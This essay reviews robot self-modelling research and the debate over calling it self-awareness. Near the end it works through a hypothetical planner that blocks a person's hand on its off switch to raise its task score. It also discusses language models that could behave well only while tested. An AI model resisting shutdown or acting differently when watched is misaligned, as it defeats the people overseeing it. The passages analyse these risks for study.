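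The model learned to tell the robot's outline from a person's by timing. The robot's joint angles at a given moment must fit one of the two outlines in that moment's frame, but they probably fit neither outline in a frame from another moment. Training strengthened matches within a frame and weakened matches across frames. Because a person's outline changes independently of the robot's joints, only the robot's own outline matches reliably over thousands of frames.

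The method picked the right body in 99.69 percent of test frames showing the robot with a human. The difference in their appearance could have helped, so the team also paired the robot with an identical one in simulation, where the method scored 99.50 percent. Guessing would score 50 percent. Two general-purpose AI models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored between 43 and 63 percent with the same images and joint angles.

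These are strong results for a limited test. There were never more than two candidates, and the team made the simulated frames by randomly pairing robots that had been recorded separately. The software compares joint angles with a still outline, so it should fail if the other robot strikes the same pose, which could easily happen on a production line. The 99.69 percent is also identical to the validation score of the best settings. If the team chose the settings on the same frames, the figure slightly overstates the accuracy. Some of the alternatives did much worse, and changing a single setting lowered the score to 69 percent.

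The team then used the chosen outlines to train a self-model of the space that the body fills, much like the Columbia models of 2022 and 2025. Its overlap with the true shape was 0.902 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as with perfect labels. The overlap fell to 0.867 when the team deliberately swapped the outlines in a tenth of the frames, and to 0.107 when it swapped them in half.

Chen, Gao and colleagues also enlarged the 2025 Columbia model to fit their humanoid, and it reproduced the robot's body less accurately than their own model did. This is the closest thing here to an outside test of a Columbia model, but Hu, Lin and Lipson had designed that model for four joints, and a rival group enlarged it.

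The real robot used its self-model to reach for a small lamp and succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts, with success defined as bringing the centre of its hand within 10 centimetres of the lamp. The closest distance it reached averaged 5.1 centimetres. When the arm had to pass through a round hole in a board to get to the lamp, it succeeded in 10 of 14 set-ups. The robot could also copy a person's whole-body poses with an average error of 3.6 centimetres, but only while something held it up, because the model describes where the body is and contains nothing about weight or balance.

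Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues at Sheffield (2026) studied the same separation from the robot's own point of view in *Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model*. They laid a simulated humanoid with a camera in its head on its back under a rotating cot mobile. One network learned to separate the robot's body from the mobile by finding which parts of the image varied with the joint readings. A second learned to predict how the image and the readings would change, and it learned faster when the first was already in place. The robot's babbling was less basic than the 2019 arm's, because the program picked random targets for the hands and a ready-made controller moved the arms towards them.

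## The dispute over whether a body model is self-awareness

### From the paper to the headlines

According to Jay Richards's Mind Matters commentary on the press coverage, the 2019 paper mentions self-awareness only once, in its closing lines. Kwiatkowski and Lipson conjecture there that "this separation of self and task" may have been the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in humans. The sentence Richards quotes does not call the arm self-aware.

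Lipson extended the claim from people to the robot in the university's press release on the day of publication. Evarts quotes him there repeating the conjecture, with "this advantage" in place of "this separation of self and task", and adding that the arm's ability was "on the path to machine self-awareness". Richards complains that the scientists hoped readers would draw this inference but did not risk stating it. That is a fair description of the lines he quotes from the paper, but Lipson did state the inference in the release.

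The Telegraph, as quoted by Richards, announced "a machine capable of thinking for itself from scratch". Other headlines were milder, such as the Associated Press's *Robot, know thyself; machines get more self-aware* and TechSpot's *Self-aware machines won't be science fiction for much longer*. TechSpot's is hardly stronger than the first sentence of the release, which says that self-aware robots "have been science fiction fodder for decades" and may be getting closer. Reporters exaggerated, but the release they worked from already went well beyond the lines Richards quotes.

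Much the same happened in July 2022, when the laboratory published its work on the arm that modelled its whole body. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), Lipson called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness" and the arm's version "trivial compared to that of humans". But he told Rao that it was "a first step towards sentient robotics", a much larger claim, since sentience usually means the capacity to feel. Columbia Engineering's *Robot that can perceive its body has self-awareness, claim researchers* (2022), a copy of the opening of New Scientist's report, notes that others were sceptical. Baum (2022), in *Scientists built a 'self-aware' robot that can PERCEIVE itself*, repeats one academic's view from New Scientist, without naming the academic, that the method might lead to useful applications, "but not self-awareness". Baum gives no reason for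 this view, so it adds little to the argument.

### Lipson's definition

Lipson defended his use of the word in the interview with Quanta Magazine, arguing that any system that can simulate itself is self-aware to some degree. In his view, the degree depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it runs. Engineers can measure both, and they can compare the simulation's error with that of a model written by hand. Lipson expected philosophers to object that this is not what they mean by self-awareness, and said the discussion then "usually becomes very vague".

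A problem with the benchmark is that, if simulating oneself is enough, a factory arm that runs on its maker's equations is self-aware to some degree. Those equations are often accurate to well under four centimetres, so the factory arm may rank higher on Lipson's scale than the Columbia arm. Shakey, with its hand-written rules, would also count as self-aware to some degree, as would a laptop that estimates how long its battery will last at the current screen brightness. An essay on Robohub grants that a robot monitoring its own battery might technically have minimal self-awareness, but requires more before calling the robot self-aware.

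Lipson could reply that the machine has to learn its model. But if the group copied the trained network onto a second arm of exactly the same build, that arm would make the same predictions and plans without ever having babbled, and it would be odd to call only the first one self-aware. A better requirement is that the machine can correct its model when its body changes. This rules out fixed equations and includes both Columbia arms, but it also includes an industrial arm with automatic calibration, at least for small changes.

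Lipson might accept all of this, since he told Quanta that self-awareness "starts from very trivial things". But the claim in the press release would then be much weaker, because many machines would have been on the path to self-awareness for decades. The 2019 arm was new in how it got its model.

The scale is also incomplete because Lipson gives no rule for combining its two measurements, accuracy and time horizon. The laptop predicts a single number hours ahead, while the arm predicts a position in three dimensions only seconds ahead. The definition doesn't determine which of them is more self-aware.

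Lipson's claim about degrees is harder to defend. He said that "Where is my hand going to move?" and "Why am I here?" are the same question on different time horizons. A planner can look further ahead by chaining predictions, but even after three million steps it still predicts only the position of the tip. To represent a question about why it exists, the program would need variables for other things, such as its goals and the people who set them. Lipson seems to recognise this, because he described separate projects on modelling a machine's cognitive process. He hypothesised that the two lines of work would converge, and called it "completely a leap of faith" to believe that they would eventually reach human-level cognition.

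Berry, quoted in USC Viterbi's *Teaching Robots Self-Awareness of their Own Bodies*, also thinks body models and profound thoughts differ only in degree. But Berry's reason is that self-awareness has many definitions, each with its own gradient. This supports a weaker conclusion than Lipson's, because a robot can advance far along one gradient without advancing along the others.

Krauss and Maier (2020), in *Will we ever have Conscious Machines?*, argue that self-awareness cannot be observed from outside, because nobody can distinguish a self-aware machine from a clever program that imitates one without accurate knowledge of its inner workings. The arm's general mechanism is known, however, and nobody disputes that it predicts where its tip will go. The dispute is over whether to call that self-awareness, and measuring the tip more accurately would not resolve it. Lipson is right that his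 definition is concrete, since an engineer can use it to decide what to build and to check the result. But a philosopher can accept all the measurements and still not call the arm self-aware.

Richards objects that the arm "still doesn't understand anything", because the work only applies statistical algorithms to a robot in a new way. This is a weak reason by itself, since describing a brain as cells passing signals to each other would not show that its owner understands nothing. Mealing (2022) makes a better argument in *AI and sentience*, a post on a personal blog. People have proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are, and could hardly move without it, yet most never notice that they have it. An accurate body model can therefore work without its owner being aware of it. This counts heavily against treating a body model as reflective self-awareness, but less against more basic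 notions of the self, which do not require reflection.

### A different definition from the same laboratory

By 2026 Lipson's laboratory was using another definition. In *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026) define the self as the part of a controller that changes least while the robot learns different things. They call it a key challenge to find a principled way to quantify a machine's concept of "self", which fits poorly with Lipson's confidence in 2019 that he could already measure it.

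Researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, wiggle and bob in repeated cycles, and trained a comparison robot on a single behaviour for the same length of time. They then grouped artificial neurons that tended to be active together and called the largest group in each layer the self. In the robot with varied tasks, this group was on average 16.9 percentage points more stable than the rest of the network. Freezing it while the robot learned something new did less harm than freezing an equally large group of other neurons, while damaging it did more harm than damaging such a group. The pattern also appeared in a six-legged robot and an arm.

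In the 2019 experiment, the researchers separated self and task by design. The new networks developed a partial separation without a self-modelling component, so varied tasks can apparently be enough to produce this separation. This gives some support to the mechanism conjectured at the end of the 2019 paper, but not to its role in human evolution.

It is less clear that the stable neurons represent the robot. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues reason that the agent is the only thing all the tasks share. But gravity and the floor presumably stayed the same too, and neurons that helped with either would also be stable. Changing the floor and the body one at a time would help to separate these explanations. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues do not claim that their result amounts to reflective awareness or consciousness.

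### Criteria for a minimal self

Researchers who study the self use more specific criteria than either side of the press dispute. *Understanding the Sense of Self through Robotics* (Prescott, Vogeley and Wykowska, 2024) describes a minimal self with two main components: body ownership, the sense that this body is mine, and agency, the sense that I caused this movement. Both build on a distinction between oneself and everything else, and neither requires a creature to reflect on itself or remember its past. Prescott and colleagues add that these abilities are a matter of degree, so they agree with Lipson on at least that point.

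Prescott and colleagues also think that a suitably designed robot could have what Olaf Blanke and Thomas Metzinger call a weak first-person perspective. This requires a spatial frame of reference and a representation of the whole body, with a perspective that starts from within that body. Blanke and Metzinger consider it necessary but not sufficient for subjective experience.

Butz and colleagues begin by setting aside phenomenal experience (what it is like to be something). They ask whether a robot has the mechanisms to answer "is this my body?" and "did I do it?" To do so, it must learn how its movements change what it senses, predict those changes, and work out which events in its surroundings it caused. The table compares the 2019 arm with the criteria from both papers.

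| Criterion | The 2019 arm |
|---|---|
| Learns how its movements change what it senses | Yes, by motor babbling |
| Predicts the result of a movement | Yes, to within about four centimetres |
| Represents its whole body | No, only the position of the tip |
| Has a perspective from within its body | Doubtful, because the tip's position apparently came from outside equipment |
| Tells its own body from others | Not tested |
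| Tells its own movements from outside causes | Not tested |

The arm had part of the mechanism for a sense of agency. Under the comparator model, the standard account of this sense, a match between predicted and actual sensations is evidence that "I did it", and a mismatch suggests an outside cause. The arm also compared predictions with results, but it used a mismatch to detect damage.

Suppose somebody pushes the arm aside during a movement, so that the tip ends up 16 centimetres from the predicted point. The deformed part produced an error of the same size, so one measurement cannot show whether the body has changed or something has pushed it. Repeating the movement would help, because the push happens once, while the deformed part causes an error every time. Accounts of the experiment give no sign that the software made this distinction. So although its error signal could serve as evidence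 of agency, the software had no way to determine whether the robot itself had caused a result.

For ownership, Butz and colleagues discuss the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time. Many people begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs, and misjudge the position of their real hand in its direction. One explanation is that the brain combines what it feels and what it sees, and gives more weight to the more precise sense. In the simplest case, the estimated position is

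x̂ = (πₚxₚ + πᵥxᵥ) / (πₚ + πᵥ)

where xₚ is the felt position, xᵥ the seen position, and πₚ and πᵥ the precision of each sense. If the rubber hand lies 15 centimetres from the real one and vision gets half the weight of touch and posture, the estimate moves 5 centimetres towards the rubber hand. Lanillos and others built a robot whose estimate of its own hand drifted in this way. The drift shows that a robot can combine evidence about its body as people do, but not that it feels the rubber hand to be its own.

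Butz and colleagues also propose a single test of both ownership and agency. A robot sees three arms on a screen, two of them fake, and a hammer appears above one. Its joint sensors are too noisy to show which arm is its own. To pass, the robot must raise a finger, see which arm moves, and pull that arm away if the hammer is above it. The 2019 arm could not have passed, because its software had no way to choose between candidate bodies. The 2026 humanoid that learned to pick out its own outline had one of the abilities the test requires.

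None of these tests depends on where the robot's model came from, so a robot with a hand-coded model could pass too. Animals can also meet the criteria quite easily. In *Building and Understanding the Minimal Self*, Forch and Hamker (2021) point out that ants combine vision with body sense almost optimally, act intentionally and learn, so on a loose reading they have a minimal self. Forch and Hamker admit that the example is an exaggeration, but use it to argue that similar behaviour can come from very different mechanisms, and that building a minimal self is not the same as understanding the human one.

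The same caution applies to Lipson's comparison of the babbling arm with a newborn that "learns what it is" in its crib. Prescott and colleagues quote the psychologist Philippe Rochat, who found that infants' self-knowledge "does not start from an initial state of confusion". On this view, babies are born able to distinguish themselves from other objects. The arm is a poor model of this ability because, according to the press release, it did not know at first whether it was a spider or a snake.

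### Loss of control and the off switch

Kwiatkowski and Lipson warned in the press release that self-awareness "implies some loss of control" and should be "handled with care", but they did not explain how control would be lost. On the most modest reading, earlier safety checks might no longer hold. After the arm retrains its model, the same instruction produces different joint movements, so if an engineer had checked that the old movements never crossed into a worker's side of the table, somebody would have to check again. People would still choose the task and could still cut the power.

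In 2022 Bongard, who had built the starfish robot with Lipson, told Rao that a robot able to model itself with few resources could also model other things, including "someone reaching for your off switch". He added that what to do with that information "is, of course, up to you". Lipson's group had already worked on having one robot model another before 2019. Scientific American describes a robot that watched another spiral towards a light until it could predict the other's path well enough to work out where to lay a trap.

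A planner can work against its own shutdown without fearing it. Suppose it scores each plan by the chance that a ball ends up in a cup. Moving the ball works 90 percent of the time if nobody interferes, but the model predicts a 50 percent chance that a person nearby will switch the robot off first. That plan therefore scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If blocking the person's hand and then moving the ball scores 0.8, the planner picks blocking. An engineer can prevent this by ruling out such plans or changing how the program scores a shutdown, but has to anticipate the problem.

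The 2019 arm could not have done this, because its model had no variable for a person, a switch or the power supply. It would make the same plan whether or not a hand was on the switch. A robot would need a body model to get its arm in the way, but the danger Bongard described also depends on what else the robot models and what its planner scores, and a body model supplies neither.

A body model can also make a robot easier to control. Rao notes that if the 2022 robot's model had shown its arm as shorter than it was, its handlers could have seen the error and stopped the robot before it struck a bystander. Winfield argued in *Robot know thyself* (2012) that self-models had significant potential to make autonomous robots safer and more trustworthy.

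Writers on these questions seem to have rarely discussed the arm. A partial search found no paper on AI safety or consciousness that cites the 2019 study. It confirmed citations only in two later papers from Lipson's laboratory, one by Kwiatkowski and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues. Forch and Hamker, who wrote about robots and the minimal self in 2021, do not cite the study.

### What language models know about themselves

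Researchers also use "self-awareness" to mean knowledge of one's own abilities, habits or situation, which a language model may have without a body. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews this work using four abilities a system should have: modeling its own processing, running that model on hypothetical inputs, comparing the predictions with what happens, and changing itself accordingly.

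The 2019 arm did something similar on every point, but it modeled only its body, not its software. It could predict where its gripper would go, but not whether its planner would find a solution or how much babbling it would need after damage. Language models, by contrast, have some knowledge of their own abilities and tendencies, but not of a body. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are better at judging whether they can answer a question, and that models given extra training can describe tendencies they picked up from it, such as a preference for risk.

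Researchers disagree about whether language models learn such things by introspection. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some private access to itself. Song and colleagues compared 21 models and found no such advantage in judgments about language. They propose that real introspection must be more reliable or require less computation than observation from outside. The arm did not introspect by that standard, because anyone with its records of commands and positions could have trained the same self-model.

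Knowledge of one's situation raises a safety problem that a body model does not, because a language model that can recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. The arm's model did not distinguish between a test and ordinary use, and people could check its predictions by measuring the arm's position.

Zhang and colleagues worry most about systems that can rewrite themselves. They prove that when an idealised program has full access to its own code, no safety rule written into that code is guaranteed to survive, and they conclude that people must enforce such rules from outside. They find no evidence that current language models have this kind of access. The Columbia arm revised only the part of its software that modelled its body, and only people could change its goals and planner.
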